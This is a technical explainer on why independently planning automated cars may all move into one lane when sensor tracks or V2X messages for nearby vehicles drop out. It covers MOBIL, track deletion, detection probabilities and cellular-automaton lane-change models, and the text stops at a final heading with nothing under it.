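# Why self-driving cars that plan separately can all move into the same lane when nearby vehicles drop out

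## How a self-driving car decides to change lanes

A self-driving car's planner is the software that works out where the car will go over the next few seconds, using sensor data about the road and the traffic. When several such cars share a road, each planner usually chooses a path without coordinating with the others. This is called independent planning, and it resembles ordinary human driving, in which people watch each other and react. However, if several planners lose the same nearby vehicles from their input at the same moment, each may treat the gap as open road, and several cars may move into it together.

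In a hypothetical example, twelve automated cars drive on a three-lane motorway, six in the left lane and six in the right. Each has a desired speed of 120 km/h but is travelling at 90 km/h behind slower traffic. Other vehicles fill the middle lane, then all disappear from the input of all twelve planners. Such a loss is called a dropout, and it can happen because a vehicle left or stopped, its radio stopped transmitting, or the sensors lost it. Each car now has slow traffic ahead and an apparently open lane beside it. If all twelve move toward that lane, they converge on the same stretch of road from both sides.

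This scenario is hypothetical. No known report of a road incident documents the whole sequence, from the dropout to the cars all moving into one lane, but there is evidence for parts of it. On public roads, people have observed groups of robotaxis (driverless taxis) stopping at about the same time. In simulations, researchers have watched blocks of cars change lanes in step, and they have deleted vehicles from scenes to see how a planner responds. The claim that these events would occur together on a real road is an inference.

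### From sensors to a path

Perception software groups measurements from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into objects. It keeps a running estimate, called a track, of each nearby vehicle's position and speed. Prediction software uses each track to forecast where that vehicle will be over the next few seconds. The planner generates candidate paths for its own car, checks them for collisions against the forecasts, scores them and picks one. The car follows that path for a fraction of a second before the cycle starts again with new measurements, repeating several times a second.

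A lane change therefore spans many planning cycles, so the planner can revise its decision partway through. In Vissim, a commercial traffic simulator, a lane change takes 3 seconds by default, according to PTV Group's *Decision models for lane changes*. A car travelling at 90 km/h covers 75 metres in that time.

The middle of this process can be simple. The Predictive Driver Model (PDM), a research planner, assumes that every other vehicle will hold its present velocity. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) builds on PDM, starting with fifteen candidate paths along the current lane. These combine five target speeds, from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit, with three sideways positions a metre apart. None of these paths leaves the lane, so the extended planner adds candidates along every lane of the route. In one test scene, the car needed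 several lane changes in a row to reach its goal, and only the extended planner, of those compared, proposed any. A planner cannot pick a path it never generated, so the failure in the twelve-car scene requires planners that include the neighbouring lane among their candidates.

### The MOBIL rule

Once the neighbouring lane is on the list, the planner must decide whether to take it. The simplest test is gap acceptance, which checks whether the space ahead and behind in the target lane is large enough. Vissim does this for voluntary lane changes by comparing the distances to the new leader and from the new follower with the safety distances that each driver wants. In *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, Treiber and Kesting (2010) consider rules based only on gaps insufficient, because speed differences play a crucial role. A gap of twenty metres is comfortable in front of a slower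 vehicle but not in front of a much faster one.

In 2007, Kesting, Treiber and Helbing introduced MOBIL ("Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes"), a rule that handles gaps and speeds together by converting both into accelerations. They wrote it for simulated human drivers, but researchers have since used it in work on automated cars. In *MOBIL-based Traffic Prediction and Interaction-aware Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Highway Driving*, Zhang, Zeinali and colleagues use it to predict the sideways moves of both the automated car and the vehicles around it.

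MOBIL takes its accelerations from a separate car-following formula. The usual partner is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which gives a car's acceleration as

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its desired speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle in front and Δ*v* the speed at which the car is closing that gap. The desired gap *s*\* grows with *v* and Δ*v*. The remaining symbols set the driving style. In *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008) give a "normal" driver a maximum acceleration *a* of 1.4 m/s², a comfortable braking rate *b* of 2 m/s², a time gap *T* of 1.5 seconds and a standstill distance *s*₀ of 2 metres. On an empty road the last term in the brackets disappears and the car accelerates towards *v*₀.

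MOBIL then sets two conditions. The first protects the new follower, the vehicle that would end up behind the car in the target lane:

$$\tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}}$$

The tilde marks an acceleration after the lane change. The new follower must not have to brake harder than a safe limit, which Kesting and colleagues put at about 4 m/s². The second condition settles whether the change is worth making:

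$$(\tilde a_c - a_c) + p\,\big[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)\big] > \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

The first bracket is the car's own gain in acceleration. The square bracket adds up the gains and losses in acceleration for the new follower *n* and the old follower *o*, the vehicle that the car leaves behind. The politeness factor *p* sets how much these gains and losses count. At *p* = 0 the driver ignores them, and at *p* = 1 they count as much as the driver's own. The threshold Δ*a*<sub>th</sub> stops cars from changing lanes for trivial advantages. In countries with a keep-right rule, the formula needs another constant that favours the right lane, which the example below leaves out.

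In this example, one of the six cars in the left lane drives at 90 km/h with normal-driver settings and a 48-metre gap both ahead and behind. At that gap its IDM acceleration is practically zero, so it stays at 90 km/h. The example uses *p* = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.2 m/s². In the first case, the middle lane is full of 5-metre cars, also driving at 90 km/h with 48-metre gaps, so the car would have 21.5 metres free ahead and behind if it moved over. In the second case, those middle-lane cars have vanished from the input.

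| After the lane change, in m/s² | Middle lane full | Middle lane missing from the input |
|---|---|---|
| Own acceleration | −3.8 | +1.0 |
| New follower's acceleration | −3.8 | no follower in the input |
| Old follower's acceleration | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Left side of the incentive condition | −4.4 | +1.1 |
| Result | stay | change |

When the middle lane is full, the lane change barely meets the safety condition but fails the incentive condition, so the car stays in its lane. If the new follower had been travelling at 100 km/h, it would have had to brake at almost 13 m/s², more than a car can manage on a normal road, and the safety condition would have failed too. When the vehicles in the middle lane are missing from the calculation, the incentive is more than five times the threshold and there is no follower for the safety condition to test, so the car changes lanes. That decision is correct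 if the lane really is empty.

Raising the politeness setting *p* increases the car's incentive to change lanes here, because the old follower gains when the car moves out of its way. At *p* = 1, the total rises from 1.1 to 1.7. Neither condition includes a term for a car in the right lane, on the far side of the gap, because that car is in neither the old lane nor the target lane. However, that car's own planner, with the same settings and spacing, also calculates a total of 1.1.

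### What it means to plan independently

An independent planner takes the tracks of other cars as input, and most of its work is avoiding them. But it treats them as moving obstacles, each with a forecast, and doesn't account for the other cars also choosing a move at that moment.

*Navigating Congested Environments with Risk Level Sets* (Pierson, Schwarting and colleagues, 2018) describes a highway planner that treats everything around the car as "dynamic obstacles". The planner gives each point on the road a risk, which is the sum of contributions from the surrounding vehicles. Each contribution is highest at the vehicle itself and is stretched in its direction of travel. The car may go wherever the total risk stays below a threshold. The method also assumes that other vehicles are "self-preserving", meaning that they will stop before a collision if they have room. This assumption is about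 braking and gives the planner no information about which lane another car is about to choose.

*JPPD* (2026), which proposes an alternative, writes the standard arrangement as an approximation. In slightly simplified notation:

$$p(\text{own path, others' paths} \mid \text{scene}) \approx p(\text{own path} \mid \text{forecast, scene}) \times p(\text{others' paths} \mid \text{scene})$$

The prediction software computes the last factor first, without considering the car's own path. It then gives the planner a forecast, often a single average or a small set of samples, which stays fixed whatever paths the planner goes on to evaluate. In the twelve-car scene, PDM assumes constant velocity, so each planner's forecast has the other eleven cars continuing straight ahead. That forecast is reasonable until all twelve planners act on it. A better predictor might account for the open lane beside the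 other cars and assign some probability to their moving into it.

Researchers usually criticise this design for making the car too cautious. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes this caution to the one-way arrangement's assumption that the car will yield to everyone else. But the car can only yield to vehicles in its forecast, so it loses this caution when they drop out.

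### Joint prediction and games

One remedy is to predict all the vehicles together. A marginal prediction treats each vehicle's future separately, and *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey, writes it as a product, *p*(*s*₁)*p*(*s*₂)…*p*(*s*ₙ), with one factor for each vehicle's path. A joint prediction is a single distribution over all the paths, *p*(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ). Suppose two cars are on opposite sides of an open lane, and each has an even chance of entering it. Multiplying the marginal predictions gives a one-in-four chance that both enter. The true chance could be close to zero, if one always gives way, or close to a half, if both respond to the same opening. The marginal predictions cannot distinguish these cases. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025), by developers at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, argues that joint predictions give planners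 more reliable input and lower the risk of conflicting moves.

*JPPD* generates the car's own path together with the paths of the other vehicles, then compares the possible combinations. But each car would still run its own model, so nothing guarantees that twelve cars would choose the same combination.

Game-theoretic planning models each vehicle as a player that chooses its moves according to its own payoffs. The planner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of moves from which no player would gain by changing only its own move. When two cars are beside one open space, there are typically two equilibria, one in which only the left car enters and one in which only the right car does. If each planner settles on the equilibrium in which its own car enters, both cars move into the space.

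The other difficulty is the amount of computation, which Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out grows exponentially with the number of players. Twelve cars that can each either stay or move over give 4,096 combinations, and real planners choose among many more than two options. In a common shortcut, the car plays a separate two-player game against each neighbour and adopts the most cautious result. This scales well, but it can leave every car yielding to every other. In the twelve-car scene, nobody would enter the lane, which is safe but leaves the lane unused even if it is free. Liu and colleagues instead limit the set of players by tracing which cars' paths conflict, and they tested the method in simulated intersections.

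In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Liu (2026) try to make the larger games solvable by designing driving rewards so that any car's gain from changing its policy equals the change in one shared function. Training then converges on an equilibrium. They report that on forced highway merges, the resulting policy beat both human drivers and a policy trained by treating other cars as part of the environment, on some measures of safety, energy use and comfort. Their theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium but not that there is only one, so the two-car problem above can still occur.

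In the research literature, the one-way design was still the norm in 2025. Distelzweig and colleagues write that most existing systems fit the car's path to forecasts of what others will do, and *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) calls prediction followed by planning the classic stack. Both describe a move towards coupling prediction and planning more tightly, and *JPPD* (June 2026) is part of that move. None of these works documents the software that commercial robotaxi fleets run, which may well couple the two more tightly than the academic norm.

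Researchers have not yet shown that coupling prediction and planning more tightly improves planning, either. Distelzweig and colleagues ran several integrated planners with their usual forecasts, with perfect forecasts and with none, and found that perfect forecasts did not lead to better planning. In one scene, a planner avoided a pedestrian when it used its own inaccurate predictions but hit the pedestrian when it had the true ones. The planners' standard benchmark, nuPlan, also does not test the problem the twelve cars face. Its surrounding vehicles either replay recorded trips or follow the IDM, which controls speed but not lane changes, so a planner can score well without ever meeting another planner that is trying to move into the same gap.

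## How a missing vehicle comes to be read as a clear lane

In the twelve-car example, the vehicles in the middle lane vanish from the input, and each planner then calculates that a lane change is safe and worthwhile. Whether the change is actually safe depends on why the vehicles vanished. The planner often cannot determine this, because very different causes can produce the same input, an empty lane.

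### Three kinds of dropout

Sometimes the missing vehicle is no longer nearby. It may have taken an exit, or stopped further back while traffic drove on. Several vehicles can stop at once, as robotaxis did in Wuhan. The planner's data then correctly shows an open lane, but the lane becomes crowded if other cars move into it too.

In other cases the vehicle is still in the lane but has stopped sending V2X messages, the radio messages that vehicles exchange with each other and with roadside equipment. A car with working cameras and lidar may still track it, but a car that relies only on V2X can't detect it. *AROW* (2023), a method for deciding which car goes first at an intersection, maps nearby vehicles from GPS and V2X alone, and assumes that every vehicle is connected and no messages are lost. If a vehicle stopped transmitting, it would disappear from this map, and a car that moved into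 its place would hit it.

The sensors can also lose a vehicle that is still there. A truck may block the view, spray from a wet road may scatter the laser light, or the detection software may fail to recognise the vehicle in the data. The planner again receives data showing an empty lane, and moving into it would cause a collision.

Tracking software may handle stopped vehicles differently from moving ones. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs the collisions and near misses at the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race held by the US defence research agency DARPA in which eleven driverless cars shared a closed course. At one intersection, MIT's car, Talos, was waiting for another car, Odin. When Odin stopped, Talos's software calculated that Odin would take an infinite time to arrive, so Talos set off. Odin set off too, and Talos had to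 brake and swerve. More than an hour later, Talos made the same mistake with a different car.

Talos also classed an object as moving only above 3 m/s, because stationary objects can seem to move as the car's own viewpoint changes. Cornell's car, Skynet, was moving forward at 1.5 m/s when Talos overtook it. Talos's sensors still detected Skynet, but its software treated Skynet as a cluster of stationary objects and predicted no movement, so the planner had no moving vehicle to yield to. Talos turned across Skynet's path and the two collided.

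A similar problem may have affected an old version of Autoware, an open-source driving system. In *imm_ukf_pda_track won't track static objects*, MochiPan (2020) reported that surrounding cars disappeared from the list of tracked objects when they stopped at a traffic light, although the lidar software still detected them. This is one user's forum post, so it is weak evidence.

### The life of a track

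Several times a second, detection software reports the objects in the latest sensor data, and the tracker tries to match each one to an existing track. A detection that matches nothing starts a new track. Because detectors also report objects that do not exist, the tracker treats a new track as provisional. A common rule, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), is to confirm the track only after a set number of matches within the last few frames.

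Each later match corrects the track's position and speed. When no detection matches, the tracker moves the track forward along its predicted path and widens the uncertainty around it, which engineers call coasting. Skynet did something similar in the last half-second before its collision with Talos. Talos was too close for Skynet's sensors, so Skynet projected it forward at its previous speed and heading, although Talos was slowing down.

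If the misses continue, the tracker deletes the track. The most common method is to count the time steps without a detection, according to *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024). Some trackers use a score instead, such as the one made by Blickfeld, a lidar manufacturer. It gives each track an existence probability that falls with repeated misses, and deletes the track once the probability drops below a threshold.

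The time limits for deleting a track are short compared with a three-second lane change. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) deletes a confirmed track after 0.5 seconds without an update, and the default in Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* is one second. At 90 km/h, a car travels 12.5 metres in 0.5 seconds and 25 metres in one second.

After the nighttime tracker deletes a vehicle's track, it also has to confirm the vehicle again before including it in the output. Confirmation takes at least 0.5 seconds and five detections. Suppose a truck hides a car for 0.6 seconds. The tracker deletes the car's track at 0.5 seconds, detects the car again at 0.6 seconds and can confirm it at 1.1 seconds at the earliest. The car is therefore missing from the output for at least 0.6 seconds, although it was hidden for only 0.1 seconds beyond the limit.

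Trackers delete tracks because vehicles do leave. *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019), which describes a baseline tracker, keeps unmatched tracks for a set number of frames so that, ideally, it deletes only the tracks of vehicles that have left. *GNN3DMOT* (2020) uses the same kind of limit and says of a track that has gone unmatched for too long, "we believe that this object has disappeared". But as *Multi-Object Tracking with Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2024) points out, a track may also go unmatched because another obstacle is hiding the object, so a count of misses cannot show whether the object has left or is hidden.

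Tests on recorded traffic suggest that trackers often delete a vehicle's track too early. The tests measure this by counting identity switches, in which a tracker gives a new identity to a vehicle it was already following. *Immortal Tracker* (2021) examined the switches that a tracker called CenterPoint made on the validation set of the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded drives. For vehicles, 99.9 per cent of the switches happened because CenterPoint had deleted the track of a vehicle that later reappeared. This is a percentage of switches, so it does not show how often CenterPoint lost vehicles.

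One improvement is to let a weak detection continue an existing track, even if the detection is too uncertain to start a new one. With this change, *SimpleTrack* (2021) reduced early terminations of vehicle tracks by 86 per cent. Early terminations still caused 88 per cent of the remaining identity switches, mostly after a vehicle had been hidden for a long time or had briefly left the sensors' view.

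Longer limits cause problems too, because the tracker also keeps objects that were never there. During the Urban Challenge, Skynet's software placed a phantom obstacle in its lane and took about two seconds to delete it. Skynet braked hard, treated the lane as blocked and reversed by a car's length, shortly before its collision with Talos. Planners designed to keep a lost vehicle in the plan have to manage this trade-off.

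### When radio messages expire

A connected car can learn about nearby vehicles from the messages they broadcast. In Europe these include cooperative awareness messages, which give the sender's position and motion. *Empirical Models for the Realistic Generation of Cooperative Awareness Messages* (2020) describes the conditions for sending one, which a vehicle checks at least every 100 milliseconds. One condition is that the vehicle has moved more than 4 metres since its previous message. At 90 km/h, with checks every 100 milliseconds, this condition alone produces about five messages a second.

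The receiving car can keep this information in a data store such as the one specified in *Local Dynamic Map (LDM)* (2014), from the European standards body ETSI. Each entry has a time stamp and a location. If the next message does not arrive, the location becomes outdated. A vehicle at 90 km/h moves 25 metres in one second, so software that uses these entries needs an age limit.

*Aiding Autonomous Vehicles with Fault-tolerant V2V Communication* (2017) sets a strict time limit for messages. The receiver discards a message as outdated if it does not arrive in the time slot in which it was sent. The method also accounts for cases where a car misses an unknown number of messages in a row.

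Expiry is ambiguous in the same way as track deletion, because messages stop arriving both when a vehicle drives out of range and when its radio fails. The 2017 method requires each car to receive acknowledgements from the others before it decides who has priority, so a lost message delays the decision instead of being treated as a clear road.

The ambiguity also remains when cars pool sensor data. The cooperative tracker in *Optimizing Cooperative Multi-Object Tracking using Graph Signal Processing* (2025) also removes a track after a set number of consecutive steps without a match.

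### From unknown to free

While a track is coasting, the planner still has a vehicle to avoid, even if its position is uncertain. When the tracker deletes the track, that vehicle disappears from the list of objects. The space should now be marked "unknown", but a plain list of objects has no entry for a stretch of lane that the car cannot see. The planner checks its candidate paths against the list, finds no conflict and treats the space as free, as in the MOBIL example.

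Some maps distinguish empty road from road that no sensor has observed. An occupancy grid, for example, divides the road into small cells and can mark each one as occupied, free or unknown. A cell counts as free only if a sensor has observed it as empty, so a cell hidden behind a truck stays unknown.

Messages between cars can carry similar information. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023) defines messages in which a vehicle shares the objects it has detected, its sensors' capabilities and the regions they perceive. Tijink's field definitions, in ETSI's code repository, can indicate whether shadowing applies to a region and, optionally, how many objects it contains. A receiver could therefore distinguish a region that was in view with no detected objects from one that was out of view, but this helps only if its planner uses the information.

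Planners that learn from experience can fail to distinguish a missing vehicle from a clear lane when their input represents both in the same way. In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained four simulated cars to merge where a slip road joins a single-lane highway. For each of up to four neighbours, a car receives a flag showing whether the neighbour exists, along with its position, speed and lane. If there is no neighbour in a given place, the software enters zeros for these values. A vehicle that dropped out would presumably produce the same zeros as an empty stretch of road.

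### What false observations cost in a merging experiment

That experiment measured how errors in these observations affect safety. The cars learned together, by trial and error, but each one set its own acceleration from its own observations. In each fault, one randomly chosen car received a false position and speed for one randomly chosen neighbour. A separate learning program, the fault injector, chose the size of the error to do the most harm within a fixed limit. Its position errors averaged 9.1 metres and its speed errors about 3.5 m/s.

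| Training method | Faults | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 11.3% |
| Standard | from the injector | 22.9% |
| Fault-tolerant, without memory | from the injector | 15.1% |
| Fault-tolerant, with memory | from the injector | 12.5% |

The faults roughly doubled the collision rate of the standard method. In one run from a related test, a car received data showing another vehicle farther ahead and faster than it really was. The car calculated a gap much larger than the real one, and the two collided two time steps later. When the injector introduced the opposite error, the car braked unnecessarily and two others braked in turn.

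The memory in the last row compares each observation with earlier ones, flags implausible changes and estimates the true values. It recognised 95.8 per cent of the faults and reduced the average position error to 3.4 metres. The collision rate of the best of six trained versions still rose from 2.4 per cent without faults to 10.1 per cent against an injector that had trained specifically against it.

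The absolute rates are a poor guide to real roads, because Shi and colleagues deliberately made the task hard, with tight gaps and widely varying starting speeds. More importantly for the twelve-car example, they never changed the flag for whether a neighbour exists. The experiment shows that misjudging a neighbour's position can cause collisions, but not what happens when the neighbour vanishes from the input. They also gave the false data to one car at a time, whereas in the twelve-car example all the planners lose the same vehicles together.

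### How much a missed detection reveals

A planner could treat a missed detection as evidence, but not proof, that a vehicle has gone. Suppose the vehicle is present with probability 0.95 and the sensor misses a present vehicle one time in ten. In 1,000 such situations, the vehicle is present in 950, and the sensor misses it in 95 of those. The vehicle has gone in the other 50, and the sensor detects nothing in any of them. After one missed detection, the probability that the vehicle is present is therefore 95 out of 145, or about 0.66.

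If each miss is independent of the last, only about 9.5 of the 95 vehicles go undetected a second time, and the probability falls to 0.16. After a third miss it is 0.02. In general, after *k* independent misses:

$$P(\text{present} \mid k \text{ misses}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.1^k}{0.95 \times 0.1^k + 0.05}$$

But if one outage causes all the misses, the same 95 vehicles stay undetected until it ends. The second and third misses add no information, so the probability stays at 0.66. The table also includes a mixed case, in which one in ten of the first misses marks the start of a lasting outage and the rest are independent.

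| Misses in a row | All independent | One in ten from a lasting outage | All from one outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.16 | 0.66 |

Even in the mixed case, the probability never falls below 0.16, however long the tracker waits. Deleting a track after three misses is reasonable under the assumptions of the second column, but under those of the third, about one deletion in six would remove a vehicle that is still there.

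A car's sensor misses in successive frames are probably not independent. The frames are often a tenth of a second or less apart and show nearly the same scene from nearly the same angle, so whatever hid the vehicle in one will probably hide it in the next. The long occlusions that cause most of *SimpleTrack*'s remaining errors fit this pattern.

The miss rate of one in ten is also only an illustration. Blickfeld's tracker has a default detection probability of 0.88, which implies a similar rate, but this is a setting users can change, not a measurement. Talos detected obstacles reliably to about 30 metres and missed some between 30 and 60. Most of the accuracy lost by the baseline tracker in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced the Waymo dataset, appeared to come from misses. These could include vehicles that the detector found but put in slightly the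 wrong place.

*Context-based Broadcast Acknowledgement for Enhanced Reliability of Cooperative V2X Messages* (2020) evaluated how well cars learn about a crossing pedestrian from other vehicles' radio messages. With the standard service, a car 50 metres away had about a 50 per cent chance of receiving the information within half a second. None of these figures is a miss or loss rate for current automated cars on public roads, so the size of the problem there remains uncertain.

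### How one cause affects many planners

Independent misses are very unlikely to produce the twelve-car scene. If a planner misses a present vehicle one time in ten, the chance that it misses the vehicle three times in a row is one in a thousand. The chance that two planners both do so is one in a million, and the chance that all twelve do is practically zero. If many planners lose the same vehicle at the same moment, the misses almost certainly share a cause.

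A network failure can stop every vehicle that depends on the network from sending messages, but only planners that rely on those messages lose track of the vehicles. In the twelve-car scene, each car drives beside the middle lane, so its own sensors should still detect the traffic.

A faulty software update could also affect the sensors' output, and all twelve cars would share its errors if they ran the same version. Suppose the update made the cars ignore slow vehicles, in a more extreme form of Talos's 3 m/s threshold. When traffic in the middle lane slowed enough, it would disappear from all twelve planners' inputs, even though every sensor was working.

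Spray can degrade the cameras and lidar of every car on a wet stretch of road, although probably not equally. A large vehicle can also block the view of several cars behind it, but this is a less likely cause here. The cars on the left and right see the middle lane from opposite sides, so one truck would rarely hide the same vehicles from both groups.

When several vehicles disappear at once, a planner could treat that as a sign of an outage. Suppose the middle lane holds six vehicles, each with a 0.05 chance of having left. If they leave independently, the chance that all six have gone is about one in 64 million. An outage that occurs only once in 10,000 such situations would be a much more likely explanation. Traffic does sometimes clear together, so the real difference in likelihood is smaller, but a tracker that counts misses separately for each track doesn't take into account that the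 vehicles disappeared together.

The deletion limit can also synchronise the planners. If an outage begins for all twelve cars at once and each tracker deletes the missing vehicles after half a second, all twelve planners stop receiving those vehicles as input within about one sensor frame of each other.

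## Why separate planners choose the same lane at the same moment

When one outage removes the middle-lane traffic from all twelve inputs, the planners have a shared trigger. This can lead to correlated lane changes, where several vehicles change lanes at the same time more often than they would if they chose independently. It does so only if the planners' decision rules are similar enough to give the same answer and the planners decide before they can detect each other's cars moving. Herding occurs when correlated lane changes put too many vehicles into one lane.

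Planners can easily decide before they detect each other's moves. Suppose a car takes 3 seconds to move 3.5 metres sideways, about the width of a lane, along a smooth path that starts and ends with no sideways speed. It moves about 23 centimetres in the first half second, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary drifting within the lane, and almost 90 centimetres in the first full second. Cars that start within about half a second of each other therefore commit before their planners can reliably detect the other moves, even if every sensor works. Indicator lights could give an earlier sign, but only if the cars switch them on before committing and the other planners use them.

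### Common response and copying

Cars can also end up in the same lane because they copy each other. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, designed a car that does this on purpose. Its planner scores candidate paths in the usual way, then subtracts a penalty for moving differently from the cars around it. In simplified form:

$$\text{penalty} = \beta \times \frac{\text{difference from the neighbours' average movement}}{\text{variance among the neighbours}}$$

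The penalty for acting differently from the neighbours is large when they all do the same thing, so the car follows them, and it almost disappears when the variance in their actions is large. In one simulated scene, three cars swerved around a stalled car that the automated car could not detect. An ordinary planner hit the stalled car, while the copying planner swerved with the others. In another scene, three cars ahead took a motorway exit and the copying car followed them, although its fastest route was straight on.

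The twelve cars can move into the same lane without observing each other, because they all respond to the same change in their inputs. Copying requires one car to observe another, so it spreads with a delay. An investigator with the cars' logs could often use timing to distinguish copying from a shared response, because a car can't have copied a movement that began too recently for its sensors to detect. Giving less weight to the neighbours' behaviour would reduce copying, but it wouldn't affect the shared response.

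When several cars respond in the same way, another car could still copy them. Suppose a thirteenth car is in the left lane and still detects the middle-lane traffic. The six cars around it start moving right together, with almost no variance. Landolfi and Dragan's method compares cars within each lane as well as across the road, so it would register this agreement even though the right-lane cars were moving left. With their weight *β*, the penalty outweighs the ordinary score when agreement is strong. The thirteenth car might then follow the others towards vehicles that it can detect.

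### A block of cars that swings between lanes

Researchers produced this shared response in traffic simulations in the 1990s. *Two Lane Traffic Simulations using Cellular Automata* (Rickert, Nagel and colleagues, 1995) divides a two-lane road into cells that each hold at most one car. Time advances in steps, usually taken as one second, and each car moves between zero and five whole cells per step. With cells 7.5 metres long, the top speed is 135 km/h.

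Each step has two parts. In the first, cars change lanes by moving directly sideways. In the second, they move forward. A car below its top speed accelerates by one cell per step, slows down if the gap ahead is too short, and sometimes slows by one more at random. A car changes lanes if it meets four conditions, in which *v* is its speed:

| Rule | Condition | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another car is close ahead in the same lane | gap ahead under *v* + 1 cells |
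| T2 | The other lane has more room ahead | gap ahead there over *v* + 1 cells |
| T3 | No car is close behind in the other lane | gap behind there over 5 cells |
| T4 | A random draw succeeds | probability *p*<sub>change</sub>, at first 1 |

T1 and T2 roughly correspond to MOBIL's incentive condition, and T3 to its safety condition. When *p*<sub>change</sub> is 1, the draw in T4 always succeeds, so lane changing is deterministic.

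The cars update in parallel. Each one decides from the positions at the start of the step, and then all the cars that meet the conditions move at once, so no car can take account of a decision that another makes in the same step. *Lane changing*, a description of the rules in the traffic simulator TRANSIMS, justifies the parallel update by arguing that drivers react with a delay, so their decisions should rest on "old" information. Planners similarly rely on old information during the half-second in which a sideways movement is hard to detect.

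Rickert and colleagues describe what happens when all the cars start in the right lane at fairly high density. Each car has another close ahead and none beside it in the left lane, so they all move left. In the next step, each car has another close ahead and none beside it in the right lane, so they all move back. This swinging, which Rickert and colleagues call the cooperative ping-pong effect, continues for a long time. They also describe slow platoons that swing in the same way until the platoons break up or other vehicles pass them.

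Rickert and colleagues recount that Nagatani had already found the effect in a simpler model in 1993. His cars followed deterministic rules and could either advance or change lanes in each step. Blocks of several cars moved back and forth between lanes without advancing. He later removed the effect by making lane changes partly random.

T4 does the same when *p*<sub>change</sub> is below 1, and Rickert and colleagues report that it quickly destroys the swinging pattern. At a probability of 0.5, a block of six cars moves as a whole only once in 64 attempts. More often, about half the block moves. That spreads the cars over both lanes and lengthens the gaps, so some cars no longer meet T1.

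### What the factor of five measures

To measure the effect of T4, Rickert and colleagues simulated a closed loop about 1,000 km long. They placed cars at random in both lanes, let the traffic settle for 1,000 steps and usually collected data over the next 5,000. They counted a ping-pong change whenever a car changed lanes in one step and changed back in the next. Lowering *p*<sub>change</sub> from 1 to 0.5 cut these changes to about a fifth. A large drop is expected because each ping-pong change now needs two successful draws in a row, which happens one time in four.

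Traffic flow barely changed, and in most cases the total number of lane changes fell by much less than half. A car that failed the draw usually still had a reason to change lanes, so it tried again in the next step.

Rickert and colleagues concluded that swinging blocks hardly contributed to the count of ping-pong changes, so the factor of five does not measure how fast a swinging block breaks up. They ran two versions of the model. In the symmetric version, cars treat both lanes alike, and in the asymmetric version, they return to the right lane whenever they can. Swinging blocks should be about equally common in both, but the symmetric version had less than a tenth as many ping-pong changes.

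Rickert and colleagues attribute about 90 per cent of lane changes in the asymmetric version to an artefact that arises when one car tailgates another. Suppose a car travelling at speed 5 is five cells behind another. It checks six cells ahead, finds the other car and moves left. Random speed changes then widen the gap to six cells, and the follower returns to the right lane. This can repeat indefinitely with only two cars on the road.

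A later model, described in *A realistic two-lane traffic model for highway traffic* (Knospe, Santen and colleagues, 2002), has a similar artefact. About half of its lane changes at low density were ping-pong changes, even with symmetric rules. A car allowed for the next car's forward movement when checking for room in the other lane, but not when checking its own. After changing lanes, it could therefore find its new lane too tight and change again. A high count of ping-pong changes is not, by itself, evidence of herding.

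### Whether a dropout recreates the ordered start

In the random starts, the cars have different surroundings, so they make different decisions. One has room beside it, another has a car there, and a third has a fast car approaching from behind. The ordered start removes these differences because every car has an empty lane beside it.

A mass dropout may recreate the ordered start by deleting the vehicles that made the cars' surroundings different. This is an inference, because Rickert and colleagues never deleted vehicles from the cars' inputs, and their empty lane was actually empty.

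The simulated block also stays safe for two reasons that don't apply to the twelve cars. All its cars come from the same lane, so they keep their spacing when they move sideways together. The model also cannot produce a crash, because any car can stop within one step. When Rickert and colleagues removed T3's check for cars behind, cars cut in front of others, which stopped suddenly but never collided.

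The twelve cars approach the middle lane from both sides. In three-lane simulations, a car from the left lane and one from the right can likewise choose the same middle-lane cell in the same step. Nagel, Wolf and colleagues (1998) addressed this in *Two-lane traffic rules for cellular automata* by allowing moves to the left only in even steps and to the right only in odd steps. *Lane changing* describes the same solution for TRANSIMS.

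TRANSIMS also makes lane changes slightly random, to stop long rows of cars from swinging between lanes. *Lane changing* gives 0.99 as an example of a suitable probability. This breaks up a long-lasting oscillation because more cars fall out of step as the swings continue. After 69 swings, a car has an even chance of having missed at least one. But on a real road the first move is the dangerous one, and a probability of 0.99 does almost nothing to prevent cars from making it together. If twelve cars each move with that probability, the chance that all twelve go at once is about 89 per cent.

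### Lane choice as a congestion game

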